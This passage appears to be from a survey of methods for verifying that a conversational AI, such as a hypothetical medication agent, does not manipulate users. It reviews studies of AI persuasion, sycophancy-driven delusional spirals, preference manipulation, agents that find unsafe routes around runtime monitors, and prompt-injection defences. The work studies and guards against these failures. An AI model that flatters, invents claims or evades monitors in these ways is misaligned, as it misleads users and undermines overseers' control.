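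In the first two experiments, the AI systems moved people by about 13.9 points on average, compared with 4.7 points for random members of the public and 8.3 for debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to a charity. An AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

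Most of this had worn off by September 2026, when 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated the proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the charity experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months. Hackenburg and colleagues registered their original analyses in advance but not this follow-up.

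A user model has to describe how the AI's effect changes between the two measurements. If the measurements are ten months apart and the effect shrinks at a constant rate, it halves every 3.6 months. But the same measurements also fit an effect that nearly disappears in the first week. The medication agent talks to its users every day, so its influence would accumulate if the effect fades slowly, but might only maintain a small shift if it fades quickly. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

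They also measured the effect of whole conversations, whereas model checking requires a rule for each message. Dividing 13.9 points by the median of six turns gives about 2.3 points per turn, but the experiment provides no evidence that every turn contributes equally.

### Flattery and false confidence

A chatbot can also change users' beliefs without trying to persuade them, for example through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users and validate what they say. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that 37.5 per cent of chatbot messages in logs from people with delusions ascribed grand significance to the user.

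Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, studied a milder case with 557 people. Each participant saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they stated a guess, rated their confidence, and received another example from a chatbot. Batista and Griffiths randomly varied the chatbot's instructions.

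| How the chatbot behaved | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| gave random examples of even numbers | 29.5% |
| gave examples that contradicted the guess | 14.1% |
| praised the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| gave examples that fitted the guess | 8.4% |
| had no special instructions | 5.9% |

Seeing 8, 10, 12 doesn't help a participant who guessed "increasing by 2" tell that guess from the true rule, because the numbers fit both. Batista and Griffiths report that the chatbot without special instructions also inflated confidence about as much as the one explicitly prompted to be sycophantic. The difference between 14.1 and 8.4 per cent could easily be due to chance, unlike the difference between 29.5 and 5.9 per cent. The median session took 5.4 minutes, so the experiment provides little evidence about how long false confidence lasts.

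Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, model how such confidence could grow over a long conversation. Their user wants to know whether one claim is true or false and starts with a probability of 0.5. In each round:

1. The user states an opinion, choosing each side with the probability that the user currently gives it.
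2. The chatbot privately receives two findings, each of which supports the truth with probability 0.6 and the falsehood with probability 0.4.
3. With probability π the chatbot flatters, picking whatever reply most strengthens the stated opinion, even if it has to invent a finding. Otherwise it reports one of the two findings at random.
4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

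Each reply multiplies the user's odds by 1.5 in one direction or the other. A user who has heard twelve more replies for the falsehood than for the truth is over 99 per cent sure of the falsehood, which is Chandra and colleagues' threshold for a catastrophic spiral. They simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π. Spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot. They were significantly more common even at π = 0.1, and at π = 1 half of all users spiralled.

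A chatbot that never invents anything can also cause spirals by choosing which true finding to report. Suppose it always flatters, reporting a finding that agrees with the user whenever there is one. If the user states the falsehood, the chatbot can support it unless both findings favour the truth, which happens with probability 0.6², so it supports the falsehood with probability 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. If the user states the truth, the chatbot supports the falsehood only when both findings do, with probability 0.4² = 0.16. The table combines the two cases.

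| Replies for the falsehood minus replies for the truth | User's confidence in the falsehood | Next reply supports it: impartial chatbot | Next reply supports it: truthful flatterer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 23% | 40% | 27% |
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 77% | 40% | 53% |
| 6 | 92% | 40% | 60% |
| 12 | 99% | 40% | 64% |

At first the flatterer is no more misleading than the impartial chatbot, and it helps users who already lean towards the truth. But once a user's confidence in the falsehood exceeds about 71 per cent, each reply is more likely to raise that confidence than lower it. In a conversation of unlimited length, the user has about a 15 per cent chance of eventually crossing the 99 per cent threshold, compared with (2/3)¹² ≈ 0.8 per cent for the impartial chatbot.

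Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who suspects flattery and estimates both π and whether the claim is true. Spirals became much rarer, but for values of π from 0.1 to 0.5 they were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above that, the flattery is so frequent that the user notices it. The truthful flatterer caused more spirals in this user than the one that invents findings, probably because selecting true findings is harder to detect than inventing false ones.

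A program can solve this user model exactly, which is rare, because the trusting user's confidence depends only on the difference between two counts. A conversation of 100 rounds therefore involves at most 201 levels of confidence. But the model assumes that the user knows exactly how strong each finding is, never forgets one, and hears from nobody but the chatbot. Chandra and colleagues chose the numbers arbitrarily, though they report that the general pattern doesn't depend much on them. They go too far in describing their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people can resist, because a stubborn user who ignores the chatbot never spirals.

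Other models change some of these assumptions. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) describes one by Gallacher in which the chatbot adjusts its flattery to the user's satisfaction, which makes spirals develop faster. The paper also criticises earlier models for leaving out all outside influences, such as a pharmacist who disagrees with what the chatbot tells a patient.

In Mehta and colleagues' model, which they fitted to real conversations, every message that endorses a delusion raises the odds that later messages will too, and this influence fades with each turn. The chatbot's influence on the user has a half-life of 0.81 user turns, compared with 0.46 for the user's influence on the chatbot. A model with influence in both directions fitted the conversations far better than one in which only the user influences the chatbot. On average, the strongest influence was the chatbot's on its own later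 messages.

These results are weaker evidence of cause and effect than a randomised experiment, which Mehta and colleagues consider unethical. If a user and a chatbot spend an evening discussing the user's exciting idea, the chatbot's messages will predict the user's messages even without influencing them. All nineteen people had also been harmed or had come to the attention of the researchers' media contacts, so the fitted rates may not apply to ordinary users.

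### From an average to a person

Suppose an experiment finds that a message raises belief in a drug's safety by 13 points on average. Every user may have moved up by 13 points, or 60 per cent may have moved up by 35 points and 40 per cent down by 20 (0.6 × 35 − 0.4 × 20 = 13). The property "this message never makes a user more doubtful" holds in the first case but fails for 40 per cent of users in the second.

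Measuring each person before and after the message helps, but someone whose rating falls might have lowered it anyway. To know how the message affected Anna, the designers would have to compare her rating after the message with the rating she would have given at the same moment without it, and they can observe only one of these. Suppose 43 per cent of the people who received the message consider the drug safe afterwards, compared with 30 per cent of a control group. The message may have convinced 13 per cent and dissuaded nobody, or convinced 43 per cent and dissuaded 30 per cent, or had any effect between these extremes that leaves the same 13-point difference.

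The designers also cannot learn Anna's probabilities by repeating the trial, as they could with a coin. The first message changes her, so the second trial starts from a different state.

Batista and Griffiths consider users who state a guess, choosing it with the probability they currently give it, and a chatbot that replies with an example generated as if the guess were true. They prove that the average belief over all users and examples does not change, even though individual beliefs do. For example, if users give a claim a probability of 0.5 and examples favour the correct side with probability 0.6, then after one exchange half the users are at 0.6 and half at 0.4. After many exchanges, about half are almost certain that the claim is true and the rest are almost certain that it is false, but the average is still 0.5. A verifier that monitored only the average would report that the chatbot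 has no effect.

Some studies estimate how much people differ in susceptibility. In Mehta and colleagues' model, a typical user's message has about a 5 per cent chance of endorsing a delusion when no earlier message is influencing it. One endorsement by the chatbot raises this to about 15 per cent, before its influence fades. After the same endorsement, the chance is about 9 per cent for a user whose susceptibility is one standard deviation below average and about 25 per cent for a user one standard deviation above. The spread is uncertain because the study included only nineteen people.

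Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points for people at the lower quartile of initial agreement and 3.7 for those at the upper quartile, who may have had less room to increase their agreement. These are subgroup averages, and two people with the same starting point can still react in opposite ways.

If messages tailored to a person's psychological profile worked much better than general ones, that would suggest that some measurable traits predict how people react. The studies reviewed in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) conflict. One found tailored messages significantly more persuasive, and another found only small effects.

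### From one agent to the next

Even a rule that fits every user may fail when designers change how the agent writes or what instructions it receives, and a routine software update could do either. In one experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Its average message shrank from 294 words to 55, and its effect fell by 4.2 points, to the level of debaters who had received coaching. Batista and Griffiths used a single language model throughout, but the share of participants who found the rule in their experiment still varied fivefold with the model's instructions.

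A rule might carry over better if it referred to features of the messages rather than the agent. The number of checkable claims is a good candidate. Across thirteen groups of conversations with human and AI persuaders, it accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in average effect. The AI made about 37 such claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when it had to write like a person. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. But thirteen averages can't show how an additional claim affects an individual patient. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier work in which information-dense conversations, though good at changing attitudes, were less effective at getting people to take political action. A rule that predicts what users believe about a drug may therefore not predict whether they take it.

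How users react also depends on how much they trust the agent. If a newspaper reports that the medication agent tells people what they want to hear, the sentence "serious side effects are rare" may suddenly affect users differently, even though neither the agent nor the sentence has changed.

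## Stating which changes of mind are violations

Even if designers had a correct rule for how every message changes every user's mind, they would still need a property to check. That property can't forbid every change of mind, because changing the user's mind is often the purpose of the conversation. The medication agent should convince users who drink alcohol that the pill is dangerous for them, but it shouldn't use every possible means. The obvious formulas don't distinguish acceptable means of persuasion from unacceptable ones.

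### Judging a conversation by where it ends

The strictest property requires users to have the same beliefs at the end of the conversation as at the start, so the agent could never tell them anything new about alcohol, for example. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) discuss research that treats any significant change in a person's preferences as manipulation. They object that people change anyway and that many changes are good for them. A program that chooses maths exercises is useful only if it changes its students' beliefs, and a student may well ask it to.

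A more lenient property lets beliefs change as long as they end up true. Suppose the agent invents a study in which four patients died after a glass of wine. The user now believes, correctly, that the drug is dangerous with alcohol, so the agent satisfies the property. If the property covered all the user's beliefs, inventing the study would violate it. But so would honestly relaying the best available evidence, if that evidence later turned out to be wrong. Requiring the agent to say only true things isn't enough either. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, someone who doesn't want you to board a plane tells you about recent crashes that really happened.

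Designers can't forbid every rise in distress either, since the agent may have to give honest bad news, such as the warning about alcohol. An exception for news the user needs would still allow the agent to deliver it more frighteningly than necessary. To check for this, a verifier has to compare the conversation with one in which the agent gives the same news more gently.

### Comparing two conversations

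Comparing runs also gives a better property for beliefs, which is that users should end up believing only what they would have believed without improper influence. Checking this property requires more than one run, because it depends on what users believe in a run without that influence.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) develops a theory of such requirements. It models a system as a set T of runs. An ordinary property is a set P of acceptable runs, and the system satisfies it if T ⊆ P, so a verifier can judge each run by itself. A hyperproperty H is a set of sets of runs. The system satisfies it if T ∈ H, so the verifier judges the whole set T at once.

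Noninterference, a hyperproperty from computer security, requires that the commands of users with high security clearance not affect what users with low clearance observe. For every run, the system must have another run with the same low-clearance events but no high-clearance commands. A limit on the mean response time over all runs is also a hyperproperty, because a slow reply is acceptable if enough other replies are fast.

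Now suppose two users, Clara and David, are unsure whether a drug is safe. The agent tells each of them, "Serious side effects are rare, and nine in ten of my users never have a problem." The first claim is true, but the agent made up the second. Both reply "Fine, I'll take it", so their transcripts are identical, and both now believe the drug is safe. The table shows what each user would have believed if the agent had said less.

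| What the agent says | Clara afterwards | David afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| the true half and the invented half | believes it is safe | believes it is safe |
| only the true half | believes it is safe | unsure |
| nothing | unsure | unsure |

If the verifier compares the actual conversation with the same conversation without the invented half, the transcript is a violation for David but not for Clara, whom the true half alone would have convinced. If the verifier compares it with silence, the transcript is a violation for both. But telling Clara only the truth would then also be a violation, so this comparison again forbids teaching.

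The property covers only the effect of a lie, so the verdict on Clara may seem too lenient, given that the agent lied to her as well. Designers who want to forbid lying itself need a separate rule against invented claims, which is an ordinary property of single runs.

The comparison can also miss a violation if the agent flattered David as well, and either the flattery or the invented claim would have convinced him by itself. Removing only one of them then doesn't change what he believes, so the comparison must remove all the improper influences at once. The theory of hyperproperties doesn't determine which influences are improper, so the designers have to list them.

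Given the list and a user model, a program can search for violations. One pair of runs is enough to demonstrate a violation, and Clarkson and Schneider show that verifiers can use invariance arguments for hyperproperties whose violations always show up in a fixed number of runs. The program runs two copies of the model side by side, as Rushby did with the pilot and the autopilot, and looks for a pair of states in which the beliefs differ in the forbidden way. The 324-state medication model has 324² = 104,976 pairs of states, which is still a small search.

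*Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) introduced HyperLTL, a language for writing these properties down. HyperLTL adds "for every run" and "for some run" to an ordinary temporal logic, so that one formula can refer to several runs. The paper also presents a prototype model checker for part of the language. HyperLTL doesn't replace the logics of knowledge, because it and epistemic temporal logic can each express requirements that the other can't, as *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) explains.

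The choice between "every" and "some" matters if users' reactions are partly random. David might then end up with different beliefs after hearing the same words. A formula that compares his conversation with every possible honest one will fail even if the agent was honest, because he stays unsure in some of them. If the formula instead requires only one matching honest conversation, it will pass if he had any chance, however small, of reaching the belief without the invented claim. It makes more sense to compare probabilities. If David comes to believe that the drug is safe with probability 0.9 when he hears the invented claim and 0.5 when he doesn't, the claim has raised the probability by 0.4. The designers must then decide how large an increase counts as a violation.

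### When removing runs breaks a proof

An invariant still holds after a refinement that only removes runs, but a hyperproperty may not. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. Refining the system so that it always outputs the secret bit adds no new behaviour, but the output now reveals the bit.

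A medication agent could fail in the same way. Suppose it may recommend drug A, drug B, or whichever one's manufacturer pays more. It can recommend either drug whoever pays more, so the set of possible recommendations doesn't depend on the payments. An update that makes the agent always choose the higher payer adds no new recommendation, but the payments now determine which drug it recommends. Designers therefore have to verify this kind of independence again after every update, including updates that only restrict the agent.

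Another advantage of requiring that payments not affect the advice is that it rules out one kind of improper influence without referring to the patient's beliefs. A verifier therefore needs only a model of the agent, not a theory of how patients react.

### Whose preferences decide

The designers might let users decide which influences are improper, so that an influence would be a violation if the person it affects doesn't want it. But an influence can also change what the person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) examines this problem with a variant of the Markov decision process. An ordinary process has a single reward function R(s, a, s′), which gives the value of going from state s to state s′ by action a. The variant has a separate reward function R_θ for each cognitive state θ, which includes anything that affects how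 the person evaluates what happens, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's actions can change θ as well as s.

In one of their examples, a system can show a man conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him the theories makes him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural outlook. From that natural outlook, he values each exposure at −100 and each step without one at 10. As a conspiracy theorist, he values them at 100 and −100. The totals for three steps, starting from his natural outlook, depend on which preferences the verifier uses:

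| Preferences used | Theories at every step | Nothing at every step |
|---|---|---|
| those he has at the start | −300 | 30 |
| those he has at each step | 100 | 30 |
| those he has at the end | 300 | 30 |

The system has harmed him terribly if we judge by his earlier preferences, but treated him almost as well as it could if we judge by his later ones. An agent that aims to satisfy people's later preferences therefore has an incentive to make those preferences easy to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues think that the usual way of training language models on human feedback resembles judging by later preferences, because people rate a response after it may already have influenced them. They suggest that this may help explain flattery and deception by language models.

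Serving earlier preferences isn't a safe choice either. If the man had been a conspiracy theorist at the start, an agent that served those preferences would try to keep him one, even if he recovered for a while and wanted to be left alone. Serving earlier preferences can also change a person in ways that make him or her miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate being one. An agent that serves his initial ambition will encourage him to become a poet and then to remain one, even though by then he no longer wants to.

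Idealised preferences are those a person would have if, for example, they knew more and thought more clearly. The man's idealised preferences would presumably settle the conspiracy case in favour of doing nothing. However, nobody can put him into this ideal state and ask him. The designers would also have to decide what the ideal is, which is a moral decision even if it ends up as a parameter in a program.

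Carroll and colleagues also describe an AI trainer that can urge a tired woman to get off the couch and exercise. She doesn't want it to while she is tired, but once she has exercised, she wants it to urge her every time, including when she is tired. The states, actions, transitions and rewards have the same structure as in the conspiracy case. Yet many people would side with the woman's later preferences and the conspiracy theorist's earlier ones. If they are right, no formula that uses only this structure can give the correct verdict in both cases.

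The theories presumably convince the man through false claims, while the trainer need not deceive anyone. A model that also recorded false claims might therefore be able to treat the two cases differently. But designers would again need a list of improper influences, which the appeal to preferences was supposed to replace.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. The most cautious requires the agent's behaviour to be at least as good as doing nothing according to every cognitive state the person could reach. Even a single exposure to the theories fails this test, because by the man's natural outlook the three steps are then worth −100 + 10 + 10 = −80 instead of 30. The trainer also fails, and could pass only by leaving the woman on the couch. For the medication agent, the result would depend on the most extreme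 reachable state. If the model allows a user to become convinced that all medicines are poison, even a reminder may fail the test.

In their 2023 article, Carroll and colleagues suggested asking people beforehand how they want a system to influence them, and afterwards whether they approve of the change. Neither the conspiracy theories nor the trainer would get both approvals. The suggestion would work well for someone who asks to learn about their drug and is later glad they did.

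Philosophers, including L. A. Paul and Richard Pettigrew, have not settled the debate about changing selves. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a later article by Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton, argues that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social role, negotiated by the people concerned, instead of taking preferences as the standard. A medication agent might then have to meet standards like those for pharmacists. A rule such as "mention dangerous interactions before recommending a drug" is far easier to verify than a claim about somebody's ideal self, though people would still have to agree on the rules.

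### What each definition of manipulation asks a verifier to see

Designers could also explicitly forbid manipulation. Definitions of manipulation differ, and Carroll and colleagues sort their elements into four categories: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Each requires different evidence to establish.

| Ingredient | Evidence a verifier needs |
|---|---|
| Incentive | the agent's training data and objective, and whether changing the user improves its score |
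| Intent | what the agent expects its messages to do, or whether it adapts them to keep its influence |
| Covertness | whether the user knows what the agent is trying to change |
| Harm | how the user would have fared without the agent's action |

An incentive is perhaps the easiest to establish, because it doesn't depend on any particular user. Researchers can draw a causal diagram and look for a path from the agent's messages through the user's mind to the agent's reward. But an agent may never act on an incentive, and an agent without one may copy manipulative language from its training data.

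Carroll and colleagues describe Ashton's definition of intent, which is inspired by criminal law. Under this definition, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. Foresight is as hard to identify in a language model as belief is, but a behavioural test doesn't require examining the model's internals. If the agent changes its approach whenever the old one stops working on a user, and always in a way that preserves its influence, planning is a plausible explanation. This test also requires comparing several runs.

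Whether influence is covert depends on what the user knows, and asking the user can distort the answer, because people tend to agree when asked whether a system has influenced them. Establishing harm requires comparing the outcome with what would otherwise have happened and judging which changes are bad. For political opinions, any such judgement will be controversial.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, quoted by Carroll and colleagues, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". This definition doesn't require harm. To apply it, a verifier would need to know what the agent was trying to do, what the user noticed, and which weakness the agent exploited. Marcia Baron requires only that a manipulator have an aim and be reckless about how to achieve it; the manipulator need not be aware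 of an intention to manipulate. Brännström and colleagues' three conditions for dialogue games resemble Susser's in requiring intent and concealment, but they don't mention vulnerabilities.

Suppose a user drinks, and the medication agent shows them a photograph of a patient in intensive care, openly explaining that it wants to frighten them into stopping. On Susser's account this isn't manipulation, because nothing is covert. Other philosophers define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, and on their view it might be, depending on whether the user thought about the risk or just panicked. If manipulation has to leave people worse off overall, the agent hasn't manipulated the user as long as they benefit from not drinking. The verifier therefore needs evidence about the user's awareness under the first definition, their reasoning under the second and their health under the third.

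Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably requires covertness. They count an influence that people know about as persuasion if they assent to it and as coercion if they don't. But suppose an app tells users who want to cancel that it will be lonely without them. A user may see through this, resent it, and stay anyway. That would be coercion by their criterion, but not by another definition they cite, which requires that the victim have only one acceptable choice. "Manipulation" seems a better word for it than "persuasion" or "coercion". *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) likewise accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

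### The European ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans placing some manipulative AI systems on the market, putting them into service or using them. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes the opening of the provision, which covers "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if all the further conditions in the provision also hold.

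| Element of the ban | What a formula would need |
|---|---|
| The system uses a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique | a list of techniques and, for deception, a record of what the system had reason to believe |
| The objective or effect is to distort behaviour materially | a measure of behaviour and a threshold |
| The technique appreciably impairs the ability to make an informed decision | an agreed test of that ability |
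| The person takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken | a second run for comparison |
| This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | a probability and a threshold for harm |

The condition about the decision is a counterfactual, so this law contains a hyperproperty. Its wording leaves unclear whether "otherwise" means without the technique or without the system, which is the difference between the last two rows of Clara and David's table. Designers can formalise this condition once they have a credible user model and have chosen which comparison to make. They can formalise the likelihood of harm once someone has put numbers on "reasonably likely" and "significant". The ability to make an informed decision is the hardest element to formalise because it has no agreed variable. A model could record whether the user knows about the main risks, but someone who knows all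 of them may still be too frightened to weigh them.

"Purposefully" is also open to interpretation. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* takes it to refer to intent, but doesn't require a system to reason like a human. It would count a systematic pattern of manipulation to bring about an outcome, but not a chance occurrence. Verifiers could look for such a pattern across many runs. Under recital 29 of the Act, the provider need not have intended the significant harm.

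The ban is narrower than the property that David's conversation violated. If the drug is safe for him, the invented claim probably causes no significant harm, and the ban doesn't apply. It also doesn't cover an agent that leaves users with false beliefs they never act on. So an agent could satisfy a formal version of Article 5 and still be dishonest.

The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and the penalties for breaking it on 2 August 2025, according to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*. The Commission published its guidance, which covers personalised advertising among other practices, on 4 February 2025. A later version, the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), is dated 29 July 2025. Paul, Weiss expect the guidance to carry weight with courts and authorities, but it isn't binding,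 so a verifier can't treat it as a specification that guarantees compliance.

A regulation amending the EU AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026. It gives companies more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk systems but doesn't suspend the existing prohibitions, so the ban on manipulative techniques still applies (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*). It also adds prohibitions to Article 5 on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. These new prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026 (Radel-Cormann, 2026, *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*).

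The new prohibitions are easier to test than the one on manipulation. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explain that they cover systems intended to produce such material, as well as systems that lack adequate safeguards and for which producing it is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". A tester can try many prompts and inspect the images, although establishing consent still requires evidence from outside the system. Inspecting the medication agent's messages would not be enough to identify manipulation, because Clara and David received the same message and only David would have decided differently without the invented half.

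## What can be checked during or across conversations

Without a credible user model, nobody can prove that the medication agent will never mislead someone like David. Designers can still get weaker guarantees by checking a conversation while it happens, proving properties of the software around the language model, counting violations in a sample of conversations, or proving a result for every user within stated limits.

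### Checking what a reply rests on

Runtime verification checks a property on the current run rather than on all possible runs, so the undecidability of epistemic planning does not prevent it. It can also block a message before the user reads it.

*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu et al., 2026) presents a runtime verifier for long conversations with language models, which sometimes rely on a premise that has already been withdrawn. Suppose the medication agent says on Monday that the drug is safe with alcohol, and concludes that wine with dinner is fine. On Tuesday it withdraws the claim about the drug. On Wednesday it is about to tell the user that wine at a party is also fine because wine with dinner is, even though the conclusion about dinner depended on the withdrawn claim.

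The verifier keeps a dependency map with four parts:

- a model of what the parties believe, in the form of possible worlds ranked by plausibility;
- the claims made so far, the attacks between them, and the standing of each claim (active, weakened, abandoned or resolved);
- a record of who is publicly committed to which claims;
- for each claim, the other claims it rests on.

A language model called the Interpreter sorts each utterance into one or more of eight operations: observe, hypothesise, support, undermine, revise, expand awareness, resolve and question. An ordinary program then updates the map by fixed rules. "Revise", for example, marks a claim as abandoned, and "observe" adds an active claim that rests on nothing. Before a reply goes out, the program checks it as follows:

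1. It looks up the record of the claim that the reply makes. If there is none, the reply is ungrounded.
2. It checks that this claim is active or resolved.
3. It does the same for every claim that this one rests on, every claim that those rest on, and so on, skipping any it has already visited.
4. If it meets a weakened or abandoned claim, it flags the reply for a retry, a retraction or human review. Otherwise the reply is grounded.

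Wednesday's reply rests on the claim about dinner, which rests on the abandoned claim about the drug, so the program flags the reply. The program visits each claim and follows each link at most once, so its running time grows linearly with the size of the map. With 1,000 claims and 3,000 links, it takes at most 4,000 steps. It doesn't use the language model or the possible worlds, whose number can double with every new proposition. Following the links backwards to find everything that rests on a withdrawn claim took less than half a microsecond, even after 2,000 turns.

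He and colleagues prove that the check is exact for the recorded map, but the map's rules have some odd consequences. A claim stands only if every claim it rests on stands, and each "support" link adds another claim to that list. Suppose the agent calls a drug safe because of a trial and then adds that a regulator has approved it. If the approval turns out to be a mistake, the verifier flags the safety claim, although the trial still supports it. The statistic that the agent invented for David, meanwhile, would enter the map as an observation, and anything that rests on it would count as grounded. The rules require observations to be sincere, but the Interpreter cannot check this from the text alone.

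The main experiments measure how well language models answer questions with the map's help, not how often the check stops an ungrounded reply. In one benchmark, a model must re-evaluate a conclusion after each of seven changes to the facts. GPT-4o got all seven right in 16 per cent of the scenarios when it read the raw text, 24 per cent with a standard retrieval method and 35 per cent with the map. In long open-domain conversations, the map raised the average score from 0.202 to 0.249 where a relevant premise had changed during the conversation, and made no significant difference elsewhere. The models tested are no longer current, and newer ones may need less help.

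The results also depend on the Interpreter. It almost always removed the right premises in the first benchmark, where each change is a simple edit to the facts. In a 13-turn conversation between engineers that He and colleagues wrote, the best Interpreter identified exactly the right operations in 63 per cent of turns. On the four turns where a claim's standing or the engineers' awareness changed, its accuracy was 30 per cent.

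Even a perfect map would describe the conversation's grounds, not the user's mind. Its model of beliefs assumes that everybody accepts every observation and, like Anna, responds to a hypothesis by lexicographic revision. The check does not use this model. The map lists Monday's claim as abandoned even if the user never read Tuesday's message. The verifier relies on known actions, an observable state, known transition rules and an agreed property, but all four concern a record that the designers define.

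### Risks that build up, and agents that find a way round

A monitor that judges each message separately can miss a problem that develops slowly. If it allows each message to raise the user's estimated anxiety by one point out of ten, ten messages can take a calm user to the top of the scale. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) calls this conversational risk accumulation and proposes scoring the whole session, using signals such as how far the topic has drifted and how much sensitive information has built up. A session score for anxiety would still need an estimate of the user's state.

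A monitor can also enforce the rules of a dialogue game. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) check messages between negotiating agents before delivery. In a companion experiment, two language models bid in an auction where honest bidding is provably the best strategy. One bid its true valuation in all 30 trials, and the other in only one, though its other bids were close. The proof was correct, but it didn't predict how both models would bid, and there is little reason to expect people to follow the best strategy more reliably.

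Most of this research concerns what agents do rather than what people come to believe. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, review 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour, and exclude work on chatbots that don't plan actions. They consider runtime monitoring the most mature method of enforcement. Monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65 per cent in one study of household agents, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences.

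Blocking unsafe actions doesn't necessarily produce safe results. In one study discussed in a survey by Dantas and colleagues, a monitor blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Similarly, a medication agent forbidden to call a drug harmless could say that nobody has ever complained about it. But the evidence is thin. Seven of the survey's nine main claims have the lowest certainty rating, and a later check found ten eligible studies that the original search had missed.

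### Proofs about the software around the model

Ordinary software controls what the language model reads and what happens to its replies, and designers can prove that certain properties of that software hold in every run. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents LLMbda, a small programming language for this purpose. The paper mainly addresses prompt injection, in which an agent obeys instructions hidden in text it was only supposed to read. The same method can ensure that a manufacturer's payments don't affect the medication agent's advice.

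In LLMbda, every value has a label that records where it came from, such as "secret" or "untrusted". A value computed from several others takes on all their labels. Conversations with the language model have labels too, so once the program has sent the model a secret, all later replies in that conversation count as secret. The program can also open a side conversation and then return to the main one, which is unchanged.

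Suppose the designers label the payments as secret and require that advice to patients not carry that label. If the program shows the model the payments and then asks for a recommendation in the same conversation, the recommendation is also labeled secret and the program stops. If the program handles the payments in a separate conversation and doesn't use the result for the advice, it can send the recommendation to the patient.

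The labels must also account for what a program doesn't do. Suppose a program starts with drug B and switches to drug A only if A's manufacturer pays more. If it stays with B, its choice still depends on the payments, even though it hasn't copied any secret. Garby and colleagues found this kind of leak in CaMeL, an earlier system. In LLMbda, the result of a choice takes the label of whatever the choice depended on.

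Every program in the language provably satisfies a form of noninterference, the hyperproperty from computer security, even if it runs code written by the model. For any two runs whose inputs differ only in the payments, the theorem guarantees a single distribution, with total probability at most 1, that gives every non-secret output at least as much probability as either run does. If the program always finishes, both runs must give each of these outputs the same probability, so the payments make no difference to the advice. If the program fails to finish in at most 2 per cent of runs, whatever the payments, then the payments can change the probability of any particular advice by at most two percentage points.

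The proof uses a hypothetical version of the program that skips every secret computation and inserts a dummy value. This version behaves the same whatever the payments are. It also produces each non-secret output at least as often as the real program, since it can't get stuck in a part it skips. It therefore provides the single distribution the theorem requires. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified the argument, and the same theorems apply to the interpreter that runs the agents.

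The theorem holds even if the language model is dishonest or incompetent, provided that the probabilities of its replies depend only on the conversation it receives. It would not apply to a model that secretly retained information from other conversations. Nor does it cover influence through training. If a drug manufacturer paid for flattering articles that ended up in the training data, the model could favour that company's drug without any secret entering the program.

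Useful agents need exceptions, which LLMbda calls endorsements. The medication agent might reduce a patient's long message about drinking to "drinks", "abstains" or "unclear" and then endorse the answer, relabeling it from untrusted to trusted. Instructions hidden in the message could at most determine which of the three words comes out, which is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of information. A second theorem guarantees that endorsements can't leak secrets.

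Garby and colleagues tested an LLMbda agent on simulated banking tasks with three language models. The attack succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. The theorems don't rule out these failures, because this agent may endorse untrusted data. Without attacks, the agent completed 65 to 75 per cent of the tasks, while CaMeL completed 67 to 71 per cent with its security checks off and 37.5 per cent with them on.

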